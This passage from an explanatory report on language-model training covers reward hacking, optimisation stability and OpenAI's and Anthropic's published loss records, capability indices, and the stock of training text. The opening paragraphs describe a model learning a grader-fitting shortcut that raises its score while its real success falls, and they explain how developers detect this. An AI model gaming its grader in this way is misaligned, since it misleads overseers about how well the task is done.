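In a hypothetical task, honest solutions pass the grader 60 per cent of the time and are correct whenever they pass. A shortcut passes 90 per cent of the time but is correct only 10 per cent of the time. As training moves the model from honest solutions to the shortcut, its score rises from 60 to 90 per cent while its real success rate falls from 60 to 10 per cent.

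Contamination inflates a model's test score without changing its performance on new questions, but fitting the grader can make the model worse at the task itself. To detect this, a developer needs to compare the grader's scores during training with those from a second, stricter check that is not used for training, such as hidden tests or an expert's review.

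## When training diverges or stalls

The failures in the previous section all begin with a network that fits its training data. Some runs fail before reaching that point, either because the loss rises sharply, which is called divergence, or because it stops falling while the network still has plenty to learn.

### The step-size limit

Take a single parameter $w$ with loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope at $w$ is $\lambda w$, so a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

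$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\lambda w = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w.$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\eta < 2/\lambda$. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a curvature of 20, which puts the limit at 0.1. Here are the first three steps from $w = 1$, where the loss is 10, at one learning rate below the limit and one above it.

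| Step size | Factor | $w$ after 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | Loss after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 | −0.512 | 2.6 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 1.44 | −1.728 | 29.9 |

The curvature of a network's loss varies between directions in parameter space. The direction with the highest curvature limits the step size for all of them, so progress along flat directions is slow. If one direction has a curvature of 20 and another 0.001, a step size of 0.09 takes about 7,700 steps to halve the error along the flat one. Training can stall this way even when there is no local minimum nearby.

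### Guarantees without convexity

This quadratic loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, so any point where its slope is zero is a global minimum. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and a point with zero slope may be a saddle or a poor local minimum. A weaker guarantee survives. If the curvature never exceeds $\lambda$ and $\eta = 1/\lambda$, each step lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla L\|^2/2\lambda$. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, $T$ steps from a starting loss $L_0$ must include one at which

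$$\|\nabla L\|^2 \le \frac{2\lambda L_0}{T}.$$

Training reaches a nearly flat region of the loss fairly soon, but the network may have learned nothing by then. This happens on parity problems, where the gradient carries almost no information about the rule the network is meant to learn.

Much more is provable for very wide networks. Suppose a network adds up the contributions of $m$ hidden units and divides by $\sqrt{m}$. If every unit's weights move by about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about $m \times 1/\sqrt{m} \times 1/\sqrt{m} = 1$, enough to correct an error of ordinary size. With a million units, each weight has to move by only about a thousandth. The slopes then hardly change during training, and the errors $e$ on the training examples obey

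$$e \leftarrow (I - \eta K)\,e,$$

where $K$ is a fixed matrix recording how far a step that corrects one example also changes the output on another. This is the quadratic case again, with the eigenvalues of $K$ as the curvatures. If they are all positive and $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the largest, the training loss falls to zero.

The guarantee covers networks whose slopes stay fixed. These networks keep the features they started with, so they miss the savings in data that Rubin and colleagues predict for networks that adapt theirs. Developers want networks that adapt their features, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

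### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Depth brings an exponential obstacle of its own. Imagine a network of $L$ layers, each of which multiplies its input by a number $a_l$. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to the original input is

$$a_L \times a_{L-1} \times \dots \times a_1.$$

If each layer contributes a factor of 0.9, the slope through 100 layers is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. If each factor is 1.1, the slope is about 14,000. In real networks the factors are matrices, but their product shrinks or grows in the same way. When the gradient vanishes, the early layers receive almost no signal, and a deep network learns like a shallow one. When the gradient explodes, a single step can move the parameters far from useful values.

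The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) points out in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* that recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, also had this problem along the length of the text. This limited how far back in the text they could learn to use information. A transformer's attention layers connect each token directly to earlier ones, so the signal doesn't have to pass through every token in between.

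Initialisation is one of three design choices that keep the factors across layers close to one, and it sets them at the start of training. A unit that sums $n$ inputs with independent random weights of variance $v$ multiplies the average squared size of the signal by $nv$, so $v = 1/n$ leaves the size unchanged (ReLU units need $2/n$, because they zero about half their inputs). The variance has to be accurate, because weights only 10 per cent too large multiply the signal's size by 1.1 at each layer, and by about 14,000 over 100 layers.

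Training then changes the weights, so initialisation alone isn't enough. Normalisation layers rescale the signal to a standard size as it passes through, whatever the weights have become.

Residual connections replace multiplication by addition. Each layer computes a correction $F(x)$ and passes on $x + F(x)$, so a layer that contributes nothing still transmits the signal intact. The corrections must be small, since a layer that always adds a tenth of its input brings back the factor of 1.1. If each correction is $1/\sqrt{L}$ times the size of the signal and unrelated to it, the squared size grows over $L$ layers by

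$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{L}\right)^{L} < e \approx 2.72,$$

however deep the network is. Microsoft AI follows a similar rule in the 78-layer model beneath MAI-Thinking-1, shrinking the starting weights that feed each residual connection by the square root of the number of such connections.

Better design could remove this problem because the exponent is the network's depth, which the designer chooses. In a parity problem, the exponent comes from the task, and better design has not removed the difficulty. But Millidge cautions that residual connections have postponed the depth problem to deeper networks. Successive layers tend to make similar corrections, so the signal grows as it passes through the network and later layers have less and less influence on it. Several recent designs aim to control that growth.

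### Training at the edge of stability

The quadratic example suggests choosing a step size safely below $2/\lambda$. But Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that networks don't stay in this safe region during training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set, and tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction. The sharpness kept rising until it reached $2/\eta$, which is 200 for a step size $\eta$ of 0.01. The parameters then began to swing from side to side along the steepest direction, and the loss jumped, as the quadratic predicts. But training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered around $2/\eta$, and the loss rose and fell over short periods but kept falling over long ones.

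Smaller steps can avoid this edge of stability, but training then takes more of them. In one experiment, training took 3,700 steps at a step size small enough to stay below the limit and 1,000 at a larger one. In a standard image network trained with almost infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the limit throughout would have required a step size under 0.0009.

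Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the swings don't grow for ever. Suppose the parameters swing a distance $x$ to either side of a point $\bar{w}$. Averaged over the two sides, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar{w}) + \frac{x^2}{2}\,\nabla S(\bar{w}),$$

where $S$ is the sharpness. Gradient descent moves against this sum, so wider swings push the network harder towards places where the loss is less sharply curved. Once the sharpness drops below the limit, the swings die down and the sharpness starts to climb again. Equations built on this idea closely predicted the smoothed path of real networks under full-batch training.

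The reason the sharpness climbs is less clear. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), it climbs more with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches, all of which developers increase when they scale. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that it climbs only if it starts below the level at which it would settle.

Language models behave in much the same way. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) devised a test that needs little compute and finds the smallest step that would make the loss rise at the next update. By this measure, curvature kept rising throughout the training of open OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues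 (2026) studied models with up to 787 million parameters and found that most were at the edge of stability for most of training. In one example, a quadratic approximation of the loss diverged when the step was 1.2 times its actual size. This edge-of-stability behaviour disappeared when the steps or batches were small enough.

Sharpness may matter more for the training stages after pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that lowering the step size late in pretraining makes a model sharper, and links this to lost accuracy in later fine-tuning. Microsoft AI lowered its step size to only a tenth of the peak, rather than the more common hundredth, because this gave better results after the RL stage.

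Neural networks routinely train successfully where classical theory does not guarantee convergence, so a missing convergence proof is weak evidence that a larger run will fail.

### Keeping a large run going

Microsoft AI trained its base model on 8,192 GPUs. The loss spiked several times early in the run but recovered quickly each time, without the company skipping data or changing settings. The spikes mostly affected computer code and coincided with too many tokens going to a few of the model's expert sub-networks.

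As routine precautions, the company capped the length of each gradient, so that one odd batch could not move the parameters far, and raised the step size gradually over the first 12 billion tokens, or about 90 steps. It also corrected a fault in the starting weights. An untrained attention layer roughly averages the tokens before it, which makes them look alike, so they go to the same experts. In an example from the report, the busiest expert received about four times its fair share of tokens. Setting the attention layers' output to zero at the start cut this to 1.6 times.

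Other faults hardly show in small models. Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiating them, so a gap of 10 between two scores makes one weight about 22,000 times the other, and a gap of 20 makes it nearly 500 million times the other. Millidge explains that the scores tend to grow as models get larger, until one token gets all the weight or the numbers overflow, and the loss spikes. The remedy is to normalise the vectors used to compute the scores. This barely changes a small model's loss, but Millidge considers it vital for a large model.

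Low numerical precision can also make a run stall. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, but shorter numbers have wider gaps between them. Microsoft AI's parameters typically start at around 0.02 in size, where neighbouring values in a common 16-bit format are about 0.00012 apart. By the end of the main run the step size was 0.00002, and Adam, the SGD variant the company used, moves each parameter by roughly the step size or less. Rounding to the nearest 16-bit value would cancel such a move. Microsoft AI kept the main copy of its parameters in 32 bits and used 8-bit numbers for many multiplications, where small errors do less harm.

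Settings that suit a small model may also fail in a large one. Suppose a unit has $n$ inputs of size 1, and a step moves each of its weights by $\eta$ in the direction that raises its output. The output then rises by $n\eta$. With $\eta = 0.001$, it rises by 1 for a unit with 1,000 inputs and by 10 for a unit with 10,000, so wider networks need smaller steps in such layers. To find out what carries over to larger models, Microsoft AI uses a "ladder" of eight model sizes with the same proportions, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. Because the benefits of a new design often shrink with scale, the company adopts a change only after testing it at several sizes. These tests can still miss a fault that appears only above the largest size tested.

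Hardware failures also waste training time. The main run spent 90 per cent of its time on useful training and lost the other 51 hours, which implies that it lasted about three weeks. Repeating work after restarts from a saved copy took 6.5 of those hours. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from machines running more slowly than they should have.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was harder to train. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the software company Weights & Biases' summary of a discussion among the team, describes kinds of failure that had not occurred with GPT-4. A rare bug in a routine for adding numbers produced wrong results without warning and took a lot of work to find. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained the model on exactly the same software and hardware stack as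 GPT-4. With the new systems, though, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people.

### OpenAI between GPT-4o and early 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4.5 was much larger, and OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much per token for it. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster from about February 2026.

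OpenAI may have been unable to make larger pretraining runs work. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. As evidence that this changed, gw cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, brought together two years of research. The commenter infers from this that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements at once, and then scaled up quickly on computing power it already had. This is an outsider's inference, and gw does not claim certainty.

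Others explain the same gap by economics. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that improving the later training stages was a faster way to get a better model, and that a larger pretraining run would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies didn't have enough computing power in one place to do such a run efficiently. An anonymous summary of an interview with the OpenAI researcher Łukasz Kaiser, reposted in *The Open Road* (2025), says that ChatGPT's success led the company to move chips from training to serving users. This is weak evidence, though it reports an insider's view.

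These explanations are compatible, since a company short of chips is less able to repeat a run that goes wrong. None of the accounts identifies a particular run that diverged. The timing of the recovery doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because new data centres and solved technical problems would both have made larger runs possible.

### A limit or a price

So far, instability seems to have added engineering work, wasted machine time and perhaps caused long delays. Measures of progress can easily miss these effects. From tests on small models, Patel and Han estimate that six years of published improvements to models reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7. They add that the improvements probably mattered most because they made larger amounts of compute usable at all, a benefit that tests on small models cannot detect.

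Scaling laws therefore hold only under certain conditions. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), also by Millidge, argues that the smooth curves appear only once the data, network design, optimiser and computing systems all work well enough together. Extrapolating a curve to a run 100 times larger assumes that engineers will remove any new obstacles. They have done so repeatedly, but Millidge suspects that most bottlenecks begin as small inefficiencies and compound with scale until progress stops, so developers may not anticipate them.

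The public record also makes training look smoother than it is, because companies have reason to describe how they trained a good model but usually keep quiet about runs they abandon. Microsoft AI's smooth loss curve therefore shows that a stable run of that size is possible, but not how many attempts fail. If instability had set a hard limit on scale, several developers with spare computing power would be stuck at about the same scale. No such pattern is publicly known, although companies in that position would have little reason to reveal it.

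## What the leading developers' training records show

Developers rarely reveal the losses of their largest models, because competitors could use the figures to judge their progress. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's training record since GPT-3.5, and twelve days later Anthropic published its own. Both records cover base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet gone through RL.

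### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI measured each base model's log-perplexity, or loss, on the same held-out sample of code from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that model, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, where a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

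Pachocki treats a language model as a compressor. A token to which the model gave probability $p$ can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions make smaller files. At a loss of 0.99, a million tokens of this code take up about 179 kilobytes, and at 0.76 about 137. The model saves that space by better predicting what comes next in the code. Pachocki argues that the various methods of AI development mostly use intelligence that comes from training such a predictor.

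The measure leaves out everything after pretraining. A base model must predict each token straight away, so a chain of thought cannot lower its loss, however much it improves the final answer. A capable model can also have a high loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable even though its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z.

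A given loss also doesn't indicate which abilities a model will have. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. It is similarly uncertain which capabilities would appear at the losses Pachocki mentions.

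### The break in February 2026

Two days after OpenAI's release, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the 13 losses. Cotra and Denain plotted them against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. With so few points, the ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times.

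Going from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 would take five or six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three years at the old one.

The slow period was flatter than its average suggests. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, as thezvi points out. The exception was the much larger GPT-4.5, whose loss was about 0.876 according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The decline resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 had a loss close to GPT-4.5's. So the first part of the fast decline only brought OpenAI's main line of models to a loss the company had already reached in early 2025.

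### What the fall would have cost with a fixed recipe

Suppose OpenAI had kept the same methods and data mixture throughout, that loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, and that there is no irreducible loss. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 would then multiply the compute by

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.76}\right)^{20} \approx 200.$$

This number is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table compares it with results for an exponent of 0.178, the rate at which the removable loss shrinks in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The floors are hypothetical.

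| Irreducible loss | Exponent | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 200 |
| 0 | 0.178 | 4.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.178 | 35 |
| 0.65 | 0.178 | 560 |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which row is closest, since researchers measured both exponents on other text and the floor for this code is unknown. The training recipe also changed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains, but would like it plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. Raschka also suggests that some of the gains may come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the training data. Such a change could lower the loss on code without extra compute.

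### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic replied through its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who also co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law study. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published the company's loss curve. The curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its capability score was well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

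The heights of the two loss curves can't be compared because, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The same model could easily have a loss of 0.9 on repetitive code and 2 on a mixture of web pages. Comparing the curves' shapes also requires care, because a curve flattens sooner on text with a high irreducible loss.

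Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but with a less distinct break than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

A jump in scale is the simplest explanation. Under the fixed-recipe rule with an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the compute, or about $7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, it would have passed that level by early 2026. OpenAI also had room for a sudden increase, because it trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 fits this explanation badly. Under the rule, reaching its loss of 0.876 would take only about twice GPT-4's compute, and a model so much larger probably used much more.

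Another possibility is that OpenAI had accumulated improvements it could not use until it solved its problems with large runs, as the forum commenter gw infers. The long-run average supports this. By the same conversion, the slow period corresponds to compute growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, and the fast period to a factor of 45. Over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5, the average is a factor of less than four a year, which is below the growth in training compute alone. The slow progress before 2026 therefore needs explaining as much as the fast progress since, and a company catching up after a delay would show both.

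Researchers may also have worked faster because AI agents wrote code and ran experiments for them. Someone at METR who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a comment quoted by thezvi, says more efficient use of compute seems to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Anthropic's record fits with large efficiency gains. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has said most Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and many with far less. Even $10^{26}$ FLOP is only five times GPT-4's training compute.

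Efficiency gains can have other causes, however, and much of the research behind a model released in February 2026 took place in 2025, when agents were weaker. If agents were the main cause, one would expect a similar break at Anthropic, which had access to agents at least as good. Anthropic's acceleration was milder, which suggests that much of OpenAI's break was specific to OpenAI, though AI assistance may have contributed.

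Part of the break may be a measurement artefact, a concern Toby Ord has raised about the curve's shape. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. A small sample makes each measured loss less certain, although much of the error cancels when every model predicts the same text. Using the same text for every model doesn't remove a bias towards one kind of text, however.

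A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI replaced its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published losses are adjusted for this. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model no better than GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.958 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then equal 0.859 on the old scale, a sizeable improvement that is not visible in the chart. This would make the curve look too flat before 2026, but it could not produce the steep fall that followed unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

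Ord also objects that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov tested this on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using text written after the models' training data ended. Losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection were strongly correlated. This weakens the objection but does not rule out a shift towards code at OpenAI.

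### Capability scores without a matching break

If base models improved so suddenly, their test results might be expected to jump as well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A fitting program then finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. Because difficulty is part of the fit, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they took mostly different tests.

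Epoch AI first rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43 per cent of the questions in its first three tiers. Epoch AI uses each model's best result across settings, such as the amount of thinking, and drops models with fewer than four benchmark scores.

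GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, arrived in 2024. Since then, the highest scores have risen by about 16.6 points a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. Epoch AI notes that several changes came at once, including heavier use of RL and more computation per answer, so the timing alone cannot separate their effects. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on.

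Kaplan's clearest evidence that loss does not reflect these gains comes from a set of OpenAI models. The scores below come from what 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes as Anthropic's internal capability measure, which is related to the ECI.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

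GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1, a reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher. If these points are about the same size as ECI points, the gap is close to a year of progress at the recent rate. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both reasoning models. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Pachocki had proposed using loss to set shared limits on development, but Kaplan objects that companies could evade such limits or shift their effort to RL.

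The two measures also disagree in 2026, when loss fell suddenly but the ECI's trend did not break. According to Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. One model may gain little from writing more before it answers, while another keeps finding and correcting its mistakes. Models with this skill score higher on benchmarks that permit long answers, but a base model's loss does not measure it. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from better base models in 2026, the ECI could have climbed steadily through both periods. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews its research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

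Ivanov's data gives a rough estimate of how much progress happens outside pretraining. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months, base-model loss and release date together explained 90 per cent of the variation in ECI scores. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best open-weight models overall. Release date is a proxy for every improvement that loss does not capture, so the data doesn't show how much of the rise came from RL. Ivanov is also unsure whether the proportion holds for closed frontier models.

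The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist uses the timing of the ECI's acceleration to question the role of AI-assisted research. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the writer looks at each company separately and finds that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores sped up only in late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because agents were too weak at the time. The second could have come from the same move to large-scale RL on reasoning, made a year later. This is a good argument about capability scores, but it cannot explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, which the RL stage does not affect.

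### Whether returns are diminishing

Neither company's loss curve has plateaued, and OpenAI's is falling faster than at any time since 2022. The flat years did not mean that pretraining had hit a limit. But both companies plotted loss against time, and loss can fall faster every year even while each further reduction takes more compute.

The limited evidence about cost suggests that returns diminish. GPT-4.5's loss was only 0.028 below GPT-4o's, a small gain for such a large and expensive model. The ECI has risen at a steady rate since 2024 while, by Epoch AI's estimate, training compute grew fivefold a year, so each doubling of compute corresponded to a gain of about seven points. The controlled experiments also show equal gains for equal multiples of compute. McCandlish's figure complicates the ECI calculation because it implies that some of the highest-scoring models used much less compute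 than the fivefold trend suggests. The index's units also depend on its formula, so seven points at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as seven points lower down.

These records cannot show how much scale, data, network design and research methods each contributed to the improvements, because all four changed from one model to the next. Developers also choose which models to release and when, so the order of release may not match the order in which the improvements were made.

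OpenAI could separate the effect of scale from that of other changes by training one series of small models with its 2025 recipe and another with its 2026 recipe, using the same range of compute for both. If the two curves of performance against compute were parallel, the new recipe would have reduced the compute needed by a constant factor. If the newer curve were steeper, the new recipe's advantage would grow with compute. The comparison would not show whether agents or people had found the better recipe. To learn that, a company would have to give similar research problems to teams with and without agents and compare the results.

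## How much data remains, and how much less training could need

Better training recipes matter more as the supply of new text shrinks. Estimates of that supply depend heavily on which text counts as usable.

### The stock of public text

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the useful stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from the size of Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

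$$\frac{250 \times 10^{9} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens.}$$

After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web. They then made two adjustments that partly cancel. Filtering experiments suggested that only 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is good enough to use, but training on that text several times makes it worth up to five times as much.

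Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on future compute and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. They estimated an 80 per cent chance that a single training run would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. That run would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, or 2,500 times GPT-4's training compute. If developers instead trained smaller models on five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out in 2027.

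The 2022 version of the same study projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The date moved because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could match books and scientific papers as training data, and that models could reread text with little loss. The estimate therefore depends as much on what developers know how to use as on what people have written. The raw counts look more reliable. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl has 100 to 260 trillion tokens, and the version that Mohri and colleagues used in 2026 has 240 trillion.

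Recent open-weight models are still well short of the limit. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, lists the first three of these training sets, and the last is from the main training phase of Microsoft AI's base model.

| Model | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33 trillion | 11% |
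| MAI-Thinking-1 base | 30 trillion | 10% |

At 2.4-fold growth a year, 10 trillion would have become 58 trillion in two years, so these sets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Growing from 33 trillion to 300 trillion at that rate would take another two and a half years. The leading closed developers don't publish their totals and may be much closer.

Progress would continue after the text ran out, because a developer could keep adding parameters while holding the data fixed. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, about half of a compute-optimal model's removable loss comes from limited parameters and half from limited data. Unlimited parameters would eliminate the first half, reducing loss as much as training with about 55 times the compute would. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the gain could match up to a hundredfold increase in compute, after which the loss levels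 off. They also estimate that adding private messages and social media, which might bring the raw stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and doing so would seriously compromise privacy.

### How much text a person needs

People learn from far less text than language models do. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay, released in audio as Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), centres on this comparison. He writes that a person, at about 2,000 words an hour, takes in some 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion, which is 165,000 times the human figure.

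Part of that gap exists because language models learn about more subjects than any person does. A model learns law, medicine, dozens of programming languages and the plots of obscure novels, and nobody learns all of those from 200 million words. But a model trained on 200 million tokens doesn't learn to talk and reason like an eighteen-year-old, so breadth can't explain the whole gap.

The forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the difference comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already had nearly two decades of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. The post cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could not recognise ladders, monsters or keys. Completion times rose from under two minutes to over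 twenty, largely because players could no longer use what they already knew about how such a world works.

The post also cites sensory input. A child hears words while seeing, touching and moving among the things they describe, and this stream, counted in tokens, may match or exceed a frontier model's training set. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain and AI, objects that people born blind, and people who are deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. By his rough recollection, more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data is visual, so the volume of that data can't explain much.

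Evolution has a similar problem as an explanation, because it cannot have passed on anything like a training corpus. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can carry two bits each, or 750 megabytes in all. DeepSeek V4 Pro's training text would fill about 130 terabytes. Evolution could have passed on a good learning procedure, useful drives such as curiosity, and a brain structure suited to the world, all of which AI researchers would like to find.

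Size is another candidate, because larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. Patel's answer is that parameters and data contribute separate terms to the Chinchilla formula, so extra parameters can replace only so much data. With the corrected values, the most data that unlimited parameters could save is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 7 \text{ times.}$$

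That is very little compared with a gap of 165,000. But the formula comes from models of at most 16 billion parameters trained in the usual way, and a brain may not follow it.

That leaves the way people learn. The post's main proposal is that the brain builds a model of the world and practises inside it, which turns a little experience into a lot of training. Some AI systems already do this. EfficientZero V2, which plans with a learned model of its environment, beats the average human score on a set of Atari games after two hours of play, though it still does poorly at games that seldom give a reward. The post concludes that better sample efficiency is available but will usually require more computation per example. Byrnes thinks a different kind of algorithm is needed. He argues that no existing method could train for the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive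 in thirty hours, even with the same data as a person.

Both sides agree that current training is missing something, but the human example doesn't show how hard it will be to find. It may also matter less than the raw ratio suggests, because a trained model can learn quickly from material in its context. For example, language models often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example. EBR-bench tests this kind of learning by having models play a board game ten times. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially with practice, almost as much as people do.

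One view in the discussion of Patel's essay on Dwarkesh Podcast was that comparing people with models is a distraction, and that the field should "lean into the alchemy" of what already works. The reply was that it makes sense for developers to keep scaling, but that studying how people and models differ helps identify what developers must still solve to reach AGI.

### Where past efficiency gains came from

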